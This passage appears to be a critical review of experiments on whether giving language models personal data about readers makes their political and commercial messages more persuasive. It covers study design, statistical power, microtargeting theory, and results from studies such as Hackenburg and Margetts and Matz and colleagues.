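# Does personalization make language models more persuasive?

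## What would show that personalization adds persuasive power?

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs, trained on a very large amount of text, that write in answer to instructions. Since about 2023, researchers have run experiments in which these models try to change people's minds on political and social questions. People who read a model's argument, or talk with it for a few minutes, often report somewhat different opinions afterwards. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define persuasion as influence that works through a person's thinking and decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. Their definition includes both honest argument and manipulation, partly because a model told to change someone's opinion will probably use both.

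Much of the worry about language models concerns personalization, which means giving a model information about a person so that it can fit its argument to them. The idea is older than the technology. Political campaigns practise microtargeting, in which they use data about people to send them different messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) recounts the episode that made the practice notorious, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to aim advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. With human writers, a campaign could afford only a few versions of an advertisement, but a language model can write a new version for every reader at very little cost.

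A message tailored to a reader may not persuade that reader any better. It can do so only if the same message moves different people by different amounts, which researchers call treatment-effect heterogeneity. If one argument works best for everybody, data about the reader can't make the message more persuasive.

### How a persuasion experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of this kind of study. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant first rated their agreement with statements about one political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in a text box. The researchers then randomly assigned most participants to talk with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position, and the rest to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards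 everyone rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp). If the control group ends at 50 and the people who talked with the model end at 58, the effect is 8 pp. This does not mean that 8% of people changed sides, since the same average could come from everyone moving 8 points or from a fifth of them moving 40.

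Random assignment makes the comparison fair because the groups then differ only by chance in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else. A control group is needed because people's answers change even without a persuasive message. People read a question more carefully the second time, or guess what the researcher hopes to see, and a simple before-and-after comparison would count those changes as persuasion. Asking people to rate their opinions beforehand makes the estimates more precise, because the analysis can then adjust for the large differences of opinion they started with. Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinion only after the message. Their comparison is still valid because people were randomly assigned to groups, but their estimates are noisier than they would have been with an initial rating.

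### The comparison that isolates personalization

The quantity this subject turns on is the marginal value of personalization: the persuasive effect with personal information minus the effect of the same model without it. As a formula,

marginal value = (personalized − control) − (generic − control) = personalized − generic

where each word stands for a group's average final rating. The control group cancels out. It is needed to show that the messages work at all, and it has no bearing on whether the tailoring helped.

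The generic message should be the most persuasive one the model can write without any information about the reader, because a weaker one would make personalization look more effective than it is. Hackenburg and Margetts guarded against this by having GPT-4 write about 200 words in both cases, with instructions to choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum effect. For the targeted messages, the prompt added between one and nine facts about the reader and told the model to use them without mentioning them. The two prompts therefore differed in their instructions as well as their data, which seems unavoidable, since a model may not use the data unless it is told to. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot readings of people's heart rate and pupil size. In a preliminary test, judges looked for replies that adapted to emotion. They found adaptation in 251 of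 252 judgments when the prompt included both the readings and an instruction to use them, but in only 7 of 252 when it included the readings alone.

Many published comparisons don't measure how much persuasive power personalization adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who read a personalized message end with an average agreement of 58.5. How impressive that looks depends on which group they are compared with.

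| Comparison group | Average final agreement | Apparent gain from the personalized message |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 8.5 pp |
| Message by a human writer | 54 | 4.5 pp |
| Same model, tailored to the wrong traits | 56 | 2.5 pp |
| Same model, generic message | 58 | 0.5 pp |

Only the bottom row gives how much personalization adds. Nearly all of the 8.5 pp gain over no message comes from the argument itself, which the model would have made just as well without information about the reader.

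Comparing a personalized model with a human opponent changes two things at once: who is arguing and what they know about the other side. The headline result of Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, compares GPT-4 given six facts about its opponent with a human given none. A model has general advantages in a debate, such as a ready supply of facts, and these could produce a lead without any personal data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against a human side that included four world-champion debaters. Salvi and colleagues also ran debates in which GPT-4 had no facts about its opponent, so their design allows the comparison that matters, between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it.

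The wrong-traits row describes what researchers call false targeting, in which the model tailors a message to traits the reader does not have, such as sending a secular liberal a message written for a churchgoing conservative. This test cannot replace a comparison with a generic message, because someone who lacks data about a reader can send the generic message instead of guessing wrong. A mismatched message can also put people off, so a gap between correct and false targeting may be mostly damage from the mismatch. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) argues that studies commonly confuse the benefit of matching with the harm of mismatching, and its two experiments show mismatching doing active harm. On US support for NATO, one of Hackenburg and Margetts's four issues, correctly targeted messages clearly beat falsely targeted ones but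 still did worse than the generic message. Hackenburg and Margetts used false targeting appropriately, to check whether the accuracy of the match has any effect.

### Traits and reasons

Researchers have given models different kinds of personal information. Hackenburg and Margetts chose ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology, partly because campaigns can find such information in voter databases. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, used psychological profiles covering personality and moral values. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models each person's prior attitude and written reasons, and in later experiments added nine more items, such as education, party and trust in AI.

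Personalization can mean tailoring to traits or answering stated reasons, and treating the two as one hides an important difference. Tailoring to traits uses facts about who someone is. Psychologists studied it long before language models, under the name message matching. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer, Madzelan and colleagues, 2022) describes message matching as fitting features of a message, such as its themes, to characteristics of its audience, such as their personalities. Answering stated reasons means replying to the claims and reasons a person has given, without using any other facts about that person.

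Suppose a model is trying to win a voter, Maria, over to a subsidy on heat pumps. If the prompt describes her as a retired nurse of 67 who votes conservative, the model might tailor its message to those traits by writing about national energy independence and the health risks of a cold house in old age. Suppose instead that the prompt contains nothing about her except a sentence she typed, saying that her neighbour's heat pump failed in a cold snap. The model answers this stated reason with figures on how current heat pumps perform below freezing and an explanation of why a badly sized unit struggles. It would have given the same reply to a student of 22 with the same neighbour.

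The distinction between traits and reasons is not perfectly clean. A prior attitude, such as a starting score of 20 out of 100, is hardly a trait and is not a reason either. Conversation blurs the distinction further, because the model reads whatever the person types, whether or not researchers have supplied a profile. In the experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the model could still respond to objections in the conversations "without personalization". Their comparison therefore measures the extra value of information collected beforehand, and a small effect is consistent with answering people's reasons being quite powerful.

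### Seeming persuasive and changing opinions

Some studies ask people how persuasive a text is instead of measuring whether it changes their opinions. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, used a five-point scale of this kind to compare political advertisements that matched readers' personalities to different degrees. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (2026) asked which messages people preferred. Reviews then mix these different measures. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers seven studies, combines attitude change with intentions, compliance and perceived effectiveness, and warns that perceived effectiveness may overstate real success.

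Ratings of how persuasive a text seems are easy to collect, and some evidence supports using them. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude. Critics reply that this is a correlation across people, whereas the choice between a tailored and a generic text is a choice between messages. If agreeable readers rate every text highly and also shift their opinions more, ratings will correlate with attitude across people, even if everyone rates text A above text B and B changes more minds. Carrella and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, describe this dispute and side with the ratings. They cite a randomized study in which the anti-vaping advertisements that people rated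 as more persuasive also left them less susceptible to vaping much later.

For personalization, the critics' worry seems the weightier one, because a tailored text is likely to sound congenial to its reader and may earn a good rating without changing anyone's mind. Hackenburg and Margetts saw a hint of this. Readers of correctly tailored messages were a little more likely to think the text would appeal to people somewhat like themselves, but the tailoring brought no detectable gain in persuasion. Measured attitude change also relies on self-report, but at least readers are reporting their views on the issue rather than on the text.

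### How many people it takes

Opinions at the end of an experiment vary widely for reasons unconnected with the message, and a small effect has to show through that noise. The usual planning formula for two equal groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and δ is the difference the researcher hopes to detect. The residual standard deviation, σ, is the spread in final ratings that remains after adjusting for starting ratings. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the test will detect a true difference of size δ.

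Suppose, for illustration, that responses have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (pp). A study then needs about 100 people per group to show that a message with an effect of 8 pp works at all. Detecting a 2 pp difference between personalized and generic messages takes about 1,600 people per group, and detecting a 0.43 pp difference, the average gain that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated, takes about 34,000. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample. Less informative comparisons often produce more striking results partly because they involve larger differences, which studies of ordinary size can detect.

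A study can be too small to detect a real gain from personalization. If the true gain is 0.43 pp, a study with 1,600 people per group would reach statistical significance roughly one time in eleven. Even if its estimate were exactly right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.0 to +1.8 pp. A confidence interval is a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers calculated such intervals repeatedly in valid studies, 95% of them would contain the true effect (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). An interval from −1.0 to +1.8 is compatible with no gain, with slight harm, and with a gain four times the true one, so it would be a mistake to report it as "personalization has no effect". If a study this small did find a significant gain, its estimate would have to be at least 1.4 pp, more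 than three times the true gain.

It is easy to make the same mistake with the P value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that there is no true difference and that the analysis's other assumptions hold. By convention, a result is "significant" when P is 0.05 or less. A larger P value leaves zero as one possible difference among many. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, five studies each find P = 0.10, so none is significant alone, but combined they give P = 0.01. Several null results on personalization could therefore hide a small real gain. In very large samples, by contrast, a difference can be significant but too small to matter.

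To learn whether personal data makes an AI more persuasive, a study has to directly test the difference between the AI with the data and the same AI without it. Some researchers in this field have instead inferred a difference because the personalized AI beat a human by a statistically significant margin and the non-personalized AI did not. In *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman explains why this inference fails. If one estimated effect is 25 and another is 10, each with a standard error of 10, only the first is significant. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, so the difference is barely larger than its standard error. Salvi and colleagues tested the difference directly for GPT-4 and reported it as significant at P = 0.04, but their *Author Correction*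 (2026) reports a calculation error and changes the figure to 0.07.

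## How much could targeting gain if the data about people were good?

Public fear of microtargeting goes back mostly to Cambridge Analytica. In March 2018 newspapers reported on the firm's use of Facebook data and the psychological profiles of voters it sold to political campaigns. The firm closed within two months. The year before, *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) had mentioned press reports that a 2016 US presidential campaign used psychological profiles of millions of citizens to keep some of them from voting, but said it was uncertain whether the reports were true.

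Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) observes in *Does Microtargeting Work?* that legal and ethical critics, who warned of lost privacy and manipulated voters, mostly assumed that targeting works. No matter how good a firm's data are, whether targeting works depends partly on how differently voters respond.

### The most that choosing a message can add

Suppose a campaign for a new bus lane has two messages. Message A raises support by 6 pp among cyclists and 2 pp among drivers. Message B raises it by 3 pp among cyclists and 5 pp among drivers. If the two groups are equally large, each message has an average effect of 4 pp. A campaign that knows who cycles can send A to cyclists and B to drivers, for an average effect of 5.5 pp, so targeting gains 1.5 pp.

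Now suppose A moves cyclists by 8 pp and drivers by 4 pp, while B moves cyclists by 5 pp and drivers by 1 pp. Each message still moves the two groups by different amounts, but A is better for both, so knowing who cycles no longer helps the campaign choose between them. (It might help a campaign with little money decide whom to contact, but that is a different use of the data.) Treatment-effect heterogeneity alone is therefore not enough for a gain, because people also have to differ in which message works best on them.

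In general,

gain = average over people of (effect of the best message for that person) − average effect of the single best message for everyone

or, if τᵢⱼ is the effect of message j on person i,

gain = meanᵢ(maxⱼ τᵢⱼ) − maxⱼ(meanᵢ τᵢⱼ)

This gain is an upper limit. To reach it, a campaign would have to know how every message would affect every person. Nobody can observe that, because once someone has read one message, there is no way to see how they would have reacted to another one instead. Real campaigns predict the effects imperfectly from traits such as age or party.

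To see how much imperfect prediction reduces the gain from targeting, suppose ten messages have the same average effect. Each person's response to a message deviates from that average, and the deviations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 pp, independently for each message. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain with perfect prediction is 2 × 1.54, or about 3.1 pp.

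Suppose instead that the predictions correlate 0.3 with the true deviations. A message that looks one standard deviation better than average for a given reader will then really be only 0.3 standard deviations better, on average. The gain shrinks in proportion:

0.3 × 2 × 1.54 ≈ 0.9 pp

A correlation of 0.3 means that the data explain only 9% of the variation in how people respond, yet they recover 30% of the possible gain. Improving the data further brings diminishing returns. Doubling the explained variation to 18% raises the correlation only to 0.42 and the gain from 0.9 to 1.3 pp. Adding messages also brings diminishing returns. With a hundred messages instead of ten, the multiplier rises from 1.54 to 2.51 and the gain from 0.9 to 1.5 pp. A language model can in effect offer a very large number of messages, since it can write a new one for every reader, but messages that resemble one another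 add less than this calculation implies.

The example also overstates the gain from targeting, because it assumes that all ten messages are equally good on average. If one message is better on average than the rest, a campaign with no data about people can send it to everybody. In the table, one message has an advantage over the other nine, and everything else in the example stays the same.

| Lead of the best message on average | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain with a correlation of 0.3 |
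|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 pp | 0.9 pp |
| 1 pp | 2.2 pp | 0.2 pp |
| 2 pp | 1.5 pp | 0.02 pp |

A lead of 2 pp halves the gain from perfect prediction and nearly eliminates the gain from realistic prediction. The personal differences estimated by the weak predictor are small, with a standard deviation of 0.6 pp, so they seldom justify sending anyone a message other than the leading one. A campaign that followed these personal predictions and ignored the 2 pp lead would do about 0.9 pp worse than one that sent everyone the best message.

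### How differently people respond

The realistic gain therefore depends on how much people differ in their responses and how much messages differ in their average effects. The best-known evidence suggests that people's responses differ little. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues from a series of randomized experiments (23, according to EGAP's profile *Alexander Coppock*) that people on both sides of politics update their views roughly in parallel when they receive persuasive information. For example, he told Yale Alumni Magazine that supporters and opponents of free school lunches can both come to like the policy more when they see evidence that it reduces the dropout rate, though they still disagree afterwards.

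Coppock argued against a popular theory that people reason their way out of information they dislike, so that it can backfire and harden their original opinion. Backfire would make targeting very valuable, because a message that won over one party could repel the other, and sending it to everyone would waste most of its effect. If both parties instead move in the same direction by about the same amount, a message that works on one should work on the other.

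But groups that move by "about the same amount" could still differ enough for targeting to help a little. In the worked example, the differences that traits could predict had a standard deviation of only 0.6 pp. Groups that differed so little would look parallel on almost any graph, yet targeting with ten equally good messages would still gain 0.9 pp. Group averages can also hide individual differences that party and age don't capture, although a campaign would need other data to exploit them. Coppock's evidence rules out large gains from sending the two parties different information, but it is less informative about gains of around a point.

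Messages seem to differ a good deal in their average effects. Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, reports that real campaign messages have small effects on average, but that one may work many times better than another with the same aim. An earlier study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, quoted by Jacobs-Harukawa, concluded that the effectiveness of advertisements varies little between people or between advertisements. The two findings conflict less than they appear to. If one advertisement moves opinion by 0.5 percentage points and another by 2, the second is four times as effective, but the difference is only 1.5 points. That difference would still be enough to cancel most of the gain from a weak predictor.

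Finding the best message takes testing. Hewitt tried many theories of what makes a message persuasive, and none reliably distinguished strong messages from weak ones. Intuition may be no better. The psychologist Tom Stafford argues, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, that young and highly political campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. Well-funded campaigns already test their messages. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analyse 146 experiments in which 51 US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. For such campaigns, the alternative to targeting is to send everyone the message that tested best.

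### Simulated campaigns

Tappin, Wittenberg, Hewitt, Berinsky and Rand made this comparison in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). According to MIT News (*Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*), they ran their experiments in 2022, before language models wrote the messages in such studies. The experiments covered two policies, the US Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements for a policy or received only basic information about it. The researchers used the results to find the advertisement that worked best overall and to train a machine-learning model to predict which one would work best on whom.

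In the second phase they randomly assigned more than 5,000 new people to a control group or one of three strategies: showing the best advertisement from the first phase, a random advertisement, or an advertisement that the model had picked for each viewer. They needed new people because, with many advertisements and many kinds of viewer, some combination will always look excellent by luck, so testing the model on the data it learned from would overstate its performance.

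Where all the advertisements argued for the same policy, targeting had roughly 70% more effect than the best single advertisement, which is the right comparison. If the best advertisement moved opinion by 3 pp, targeting would move it by about 5 pp. An advantage this large is hard to reconcile with perfectly parallel persuasion. However, it differed a lot between the two policies and came mainly from one of them, so Hackenburg and Margetts describe it as specific to the issue. In a second experiment, they used targeting to choose which policy to talk to each person about, and the benefit was smaller still. Two policies are too few to say how often a campaign should expect the larger figure.

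The experiment also varied the number of personal characteristics the model used to pick advertisements, from one to four. Using one, such as party affiliation, worked as well as using several. When Rand told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," he was referring to the added benefit of using more than one characteristic.

The formula suggests two reasons why extra characteristics might not help. First, they may overlap. A voter's ideology and moral values are partly predictable from party, so adding them barely raises the correlation between prediction and truth. Second, each further characteristic splits the first-phase sample into smaller groups, so the model has to learn the best advertisement for each group from fewer people. A campaign with far more test data could overcome the second problem but not the first. Rand points out that such data is hard for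 political campaigns to get. A shop can see at once who bought the product and use that to improve its targeting, whereas a campaign seldom learns whether an advertisement changed a vote.

Targeting can look better than this when experiments compare it with a random advertisement. On 28 October 2020, days before the US presidential election, Jacobs-Harukawa showed each person one of five real advertisements attacking Joe Biden. The first 1,416 valid participants saw one at random. An algorithm trained on their answers then picked an advertisement for each of the next 845, using traits such as age, income, party and ideology. Targeting made no detectable difference on average, or among Democrats or Republicans. Among people aligned with neither party who had not yet voted, the share who disliked Biden was 8.7 pp higher with targeting, and the share who intended to vote for him was 7.1 pp lower.

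These numbers are striking, but they come from a subgroup of 586 people. The result on voting intentions was no longer statistically significant under another standard analysis (P = 0.08), and the two groups took the survey one after the other instead of being split at random. Jacobs-Harukawa also tested whether the algorithm had matched people with suitable advertisements or had just shown the better advertisements more often. The algorithm used all five about equally, and Jacobs-Harukawa attributes 98% of the effect to better matching.

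Even so, 98% is not the share that a campaign would lose by sending everyone the best advertisement. In the bus lane example, suppose that A moves cyclists by 6 pp and drivers by 4 pp, while B moves cyclists by 2 pp and drivers by 5 pp. Random messages have an average effect of 4.25 pp and targeted ones 5.5 pp. Both strategies use A and B equally often, so this kind of analysis would credit the whole 1.25 pp difference to matching. Yet sending A to everyone achieves 5 pp with no data about people, so targeting adds only 0.5 pp.

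In a recent British experiment, one message for everyone worked better than messages tailored to each individual. *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?* (Sorace, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) broke climate messages into parts, such as an opening about jobs or energy security and pledges on transport or housing. A representative sample repeatedly chose between pairs of messages with randomly varied parts. The researchers used these choices to assemble one message from the most popular parts and to train a model that assembled a different message for each individual. They then tested both approaches on new people. The single message raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52% and comfortably beat the individual messages, which did better only among people who already favoured climate action.

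By the formula, perfect targeting can never do worse than the best single message, so the model's predictions must have been misleading. One likely reason is that the model learned which messages people preferred rather than which ones changed their minds. The researchers also found that messages a person was predicted to dislike lowered support more than messages they were predicted to like raised it. This fits the earlier evidence that mismatching does harm, and suggests that this kind of targeting might work better for turning people against a policy than for winning them over.

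### Matching advertisements to personality

The strongest case for psychological targeting comes from what people did rather than what they said in a survey. Matz and colleagues ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Advertisers on Facebook could not select people by personality, but they could select them by the pages they had liked, and the researchers had a database linking likes to personality questionnaire results. For example, liking the science-fiction series *Stargate* was associated with introversion, and liking the page "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. The targeting used only one like per person, so it was crude compared with what a firm with full profiles might do.

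In the first study, the researchers advertised a beauty retailer to introverted and extraverted women and showed each audience advertisements designed for one type or the other. The advertisements led to 390 purchases. Women whose advertisement matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those whose advertisement did not. This ratio compares matched advertisements with mismatched ones, but the published counts also allow a comparison with showing everyone the type of advertisement that worked better overall.

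| Audience | Purchases per 100,000 people shown introverted ads | Purchases per 100,000 people shown extraverted ads |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Each audience responded best to its own advertisements, which is the pattern required for targeting to help. Matching everyone gives an average of 15.1 purchases per 100,000 people, compared with 13.6 for showing everyone the introverted advertisements, the best single choice. The gain from matching is about 11%, or 1.5 purchases per 100,000 people, instead of 54%. This gain comes entirely from the extraverts, because the introverts see the same advertisements either way. Extraverts made 117 purchases when shown the extraverted advertisements and 90 when shown the introverted ones, a difference with a P value of about 0.1.

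In the second study, on a crossword app, the gain from targeting disappears. The researchers wrote one advertisement for people high in openness to experience (a taste for novelty) and one for people low in it. Among people low in openness, 0.96% installed the app with the low-openness advertisement and 0.41% with the other. The low-openness advertisement also did slightly better among people high in openness, at 0.54% against 0.48%, although that difference was not significant. Showing it to everyone would therefore have worked at least as well as targeting. The third study, on a puzzle game, compared the company's usual advertisement with one written for introverts, and the new one brought in about 15% more installs per person reached. The whole audience was introverted, so the main comparison can't show whether the new advertisement did better because it matched them or because it was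 a better advertisement for anyone. Matz and colleagues cite a supplementary analysis as evidence against the second explanation.

Other researchers objected that Facebook had not assigned people to the advertisements at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform's algorithms then show each advertisement to the people in that audience who seem likely to respond. If the matched advertisements were shown to people who were more likely to buy, sales would differ even if personality had no influence on how anyone reacted. The second study gives some reason for concern, because its advertisement for high openness reached 29,277 people in the matching audience and only 8,926 in the other.

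Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization algorithms were highly unlikely to explain their results. In a separate exchange, Sharp and colleagues had argued that the findings counted against psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *Reply to Sharp et al.* and called the effects robust. The first study supports Matz and colleagues a little on the question of optimization, because its matched and mismatched advertisements attracted clicks at the same rate. If the platform had found more responsive people for the matched advertisements, we would expect those to have attracted clicks at a higher rate.

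Later work has strengthened the general objection. Braun and Schwartz (2021), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, warn that platforms' own tools for comparing advertisements show each one to a different mix of users, even during the test. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured the problem across 181,890 comparisons on Facebook and Meta's other platforms. They checked whether the people who saw each advertisement were alike in age, sex, activity and 72 measures that Meta uses to predict their interests. In 22% of these checks, the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 tests that instead compared people eligible to see an advertisement with a random group from whom Meta withheld it, only 0.16% of the checks exceeded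 that threshold.

Most of this team work for Meta, and they regard the imbalance as deliberate and useful, because it lets advertisers see how a campaign would perform in normal use. It is a problem only for someone testing whether an advertisement's content made the difference, as Matz and colleagues were. The data come from 2025 and can't establish who saw the advertisements in 2017. But Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in the few tests, about twenty, where advertisers had given the competing advertisements identical settings for audience, budget, bidding and placement. With those settings, researchers could repeat the personality experiment with much less doubt about who saw what, and include the best single advertisement as a comparison.

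## Do messages written for one reader persuade more than messages written for everyone?

A language model that writes a message on the spot is at a disadvantage compared with Tappin and colleagues' algorithm, which had learned from people's reactions to finished advertisements. The model has only a few facts about the reader and whatever it learned in training about similar people.

The simplest test of personalization uses static messages, which people read but cannot answer. Hackenburg and Margetts ran one with 8,587 Americans. Everyone first reported ten facts about themselves: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. GPT-4, the strongest public model in July 2023, then wrote most of them a message on one of four issues. The researchers gave 10% of participants no message, 16% a generic message, 10% a message tailored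 to the wrong traits and 64% a message tailored to their own traits. Within this last group, GPT-4 received one, three, five, seven or nine of each person's facts. Afterwards everyone answered five questions about the issue.

The table gives the effect of each kind of message compared with no message, in pp. On digital privacy, GPT-4 argued against stronger rights.

| Issue | Generic | Correctly targeted | Falsely targeted | Correctly targeted minus generic |
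|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 | +1.65 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 | −4.65 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 | −2.75 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.66 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 | −1.37 |

On average, giving more weight to issues with more precise estimates, the correctly targeted messages did 1.37 pp worse than the generic ones, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.226). That P value implies a 95% confidence interval for the gain from targeting of about −3.6 to +0.8 pp. The result is therefore compatible with a sizeable loss or a small real gain, such as the 0.43 pp that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues later estimated, but hard to reconcile with an average gain of 2 or 3 pp on these issues.

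The effect of targeting varied a lot by issue. It reduced the message's persuasive effect by about 40% on China (P < 0.001) and about a third on NATO (P ≈ 0.04). On digital privacy the targeted message was more persuasive, though not significantly (P = 0.171). No message worked on renewable energy, which participants already supported so strongly that there was little room to move them. The effects of targeting on China and privacy differ by 6.3 pp, more than three times the standard error consistent with the published P values, so chance is an unlikely explanation. How much personalization adds probably depends on the issue, as it did for Tappin and colleagues, but here targeting mostly made messages less persuasive.

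One possible reason is that targeting reduced persuasion most on the issues where the generic message was strongest. If GPT-4 already has an argument about China that works on nearly everybody, an instruction to fit the reader's traits may lead it away from that argument. Four issues are too few to be confident about this, and the pattern is partly a statistical artefact, because a generic estimate that is too high by chance makes the generic message look stronger and targeting look more harmful.

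More facts about the reader did not clearly help. Each additional fact raised the effect by an average of 0.13 pp (P = 0.20), with estimates from −0.27 pp on NATO to 0.37 pp on China, none of them significant. A direct comparison of one fact with nine also found no significant difference. But 0.13 pp per fact would add up to about 1 pp over the eight steps from one fact to nine, with an interval from −0.6 to 2.6 pp, so this part of the experiment can't rule out a useful gain from longer profiles. There was also no sign that any one fact, such as party or religion, made for better messages than another.

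Hackenburg and Margetts found that people aged 46 or over responded more to targeted messages than younger people did. However, they tested six traits for such differences, and six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

They offer three explanations for the overall result. First, the best argument for a position may have little to do with who is reading it. Second, GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe. They cite an evaluation in which none of nine language models accurately matched the opinions of 22 US demographic groups. Third, post-training (training after the initial training on text, which shapes how a model behaves in conversation) may push a model towards the most common view within each group. A message for "a Democrat" would then address a stereotype that many actual Democrats find off-putting.

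*Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) documents stereotyping of this kind in messages about climate change. Several models wrote more assertively for men and younger people, and with more warmth and hedging for women and older people. The differences grew when the prompt added details about theme and region. The analysis covers the wording of the messages, not their effect on readers, so it supports only the first half of the explanation.

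### Different wording, same arguments

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested tailoring alongside conversation. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another, with 1,819, on teachers bringing their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against whatever view each participant had started with. (Those who started out neutral got an argument in one direction or the other.)

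Some participants read a generic message written by GPT-4. Others read one it had tailored to their age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, home town, party and ideology. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4. It argued its case directly with one group and conducted a "motivational interview" with the other, a method borrowed from counselling in which it introduced no arguments and asked questions meant to bring out people's own reasons for changing their minds. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

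Argyle and colleagues found that the generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had similar effects. They moved both opinions and willingness to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the weakest of the four, and on immigration it had no significant effect on opinions. The researchers had predicted that it would do best, followed by the direct conversation, the tailored message and the generic message.

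How much this counts against tailoring depends on how small a difference the experiments could detect. Argyle and colleagues say their design could reliably detect 2 pp, and in a later analysis they put the limit at about 1.5 pp. Each condition had only about 310 people per experiment. By the standard sample-size formula, groups that size can detect a 2 pp difference if people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of about 9 pp, which is plausible when the same person answers the same questions twice within minutes. But 1.5 pp is roughly 40 to 60% of the total persuasive effect. If personalization had made the messages a quarter more persuasive, the experiments would probably have missed it.

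The conversations can't fill this gap because GPT-4 had each person's background data in both kinds of conversation. Without a persuasive conversation that lacked the data for comparison, there is no way to tell what the data added. Comparing the tailored message with the direct conversation shows that interaction added no detectable persuasion when the model already had the data.

Argyle and colleagues also converted each of GPT-4's messages into a list of numbers representing its meaning and plotted the results, so that similar messages appeared close together. The generic and tailored messages formed separate clusters, so the personal data did change the writing. The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o, summarize the core argument of each message in one sentence, and these summaries overlapped strongly. They welcomed the overlap because they wanted to compare different ways of presenting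 the same arguments. It may also help explain why tailoring added so little, since GPT-4 mostly reworded the same arguments instead of choosing different ones for different people, which is the obvious way for targeting to help.

### Advertisements that people prefer

Two articles from early 2024 reached more favourable conclusions about tailoring. Both tailored messages mainly to psychological traits, and neither measured whether people changed their opinion on an issue.

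Matz and colleagues ran seven small studies, with 1,788 people in total, using GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write texts for people with particular personality traits or moral values. In the first study, 120 people saw pairs of iPhone advertisements and marked which they found more effective. In one pair, one advertisement was written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and the other for someone "reserved and quiet". People who were one standard deviation more extraverted leaned towards the extraverted advertisement by 0.40 standard deviations. In a repeat with 471 people, the figure was 0.29. Openness and conscientiousness also predicted preferences for matching advertisements, but agreeableness did not. In another study, people who valued loyalty, fairness or authority more strongly preferred climate change speeches that appealed to those values, with effects of about 0.2 standard deviations.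 The study did not find this for care or purity.

Like tests of false targeting, these comparisons can't separate the benefit of matching from the harm of mismatching, as Matz and colleagues acknowledge. Only their last study included generic advertisements. They invited back people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier, and 297 took part. For each person, they picked the trait furthest from average and had ChatGPT write advertisements to suit it, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers.

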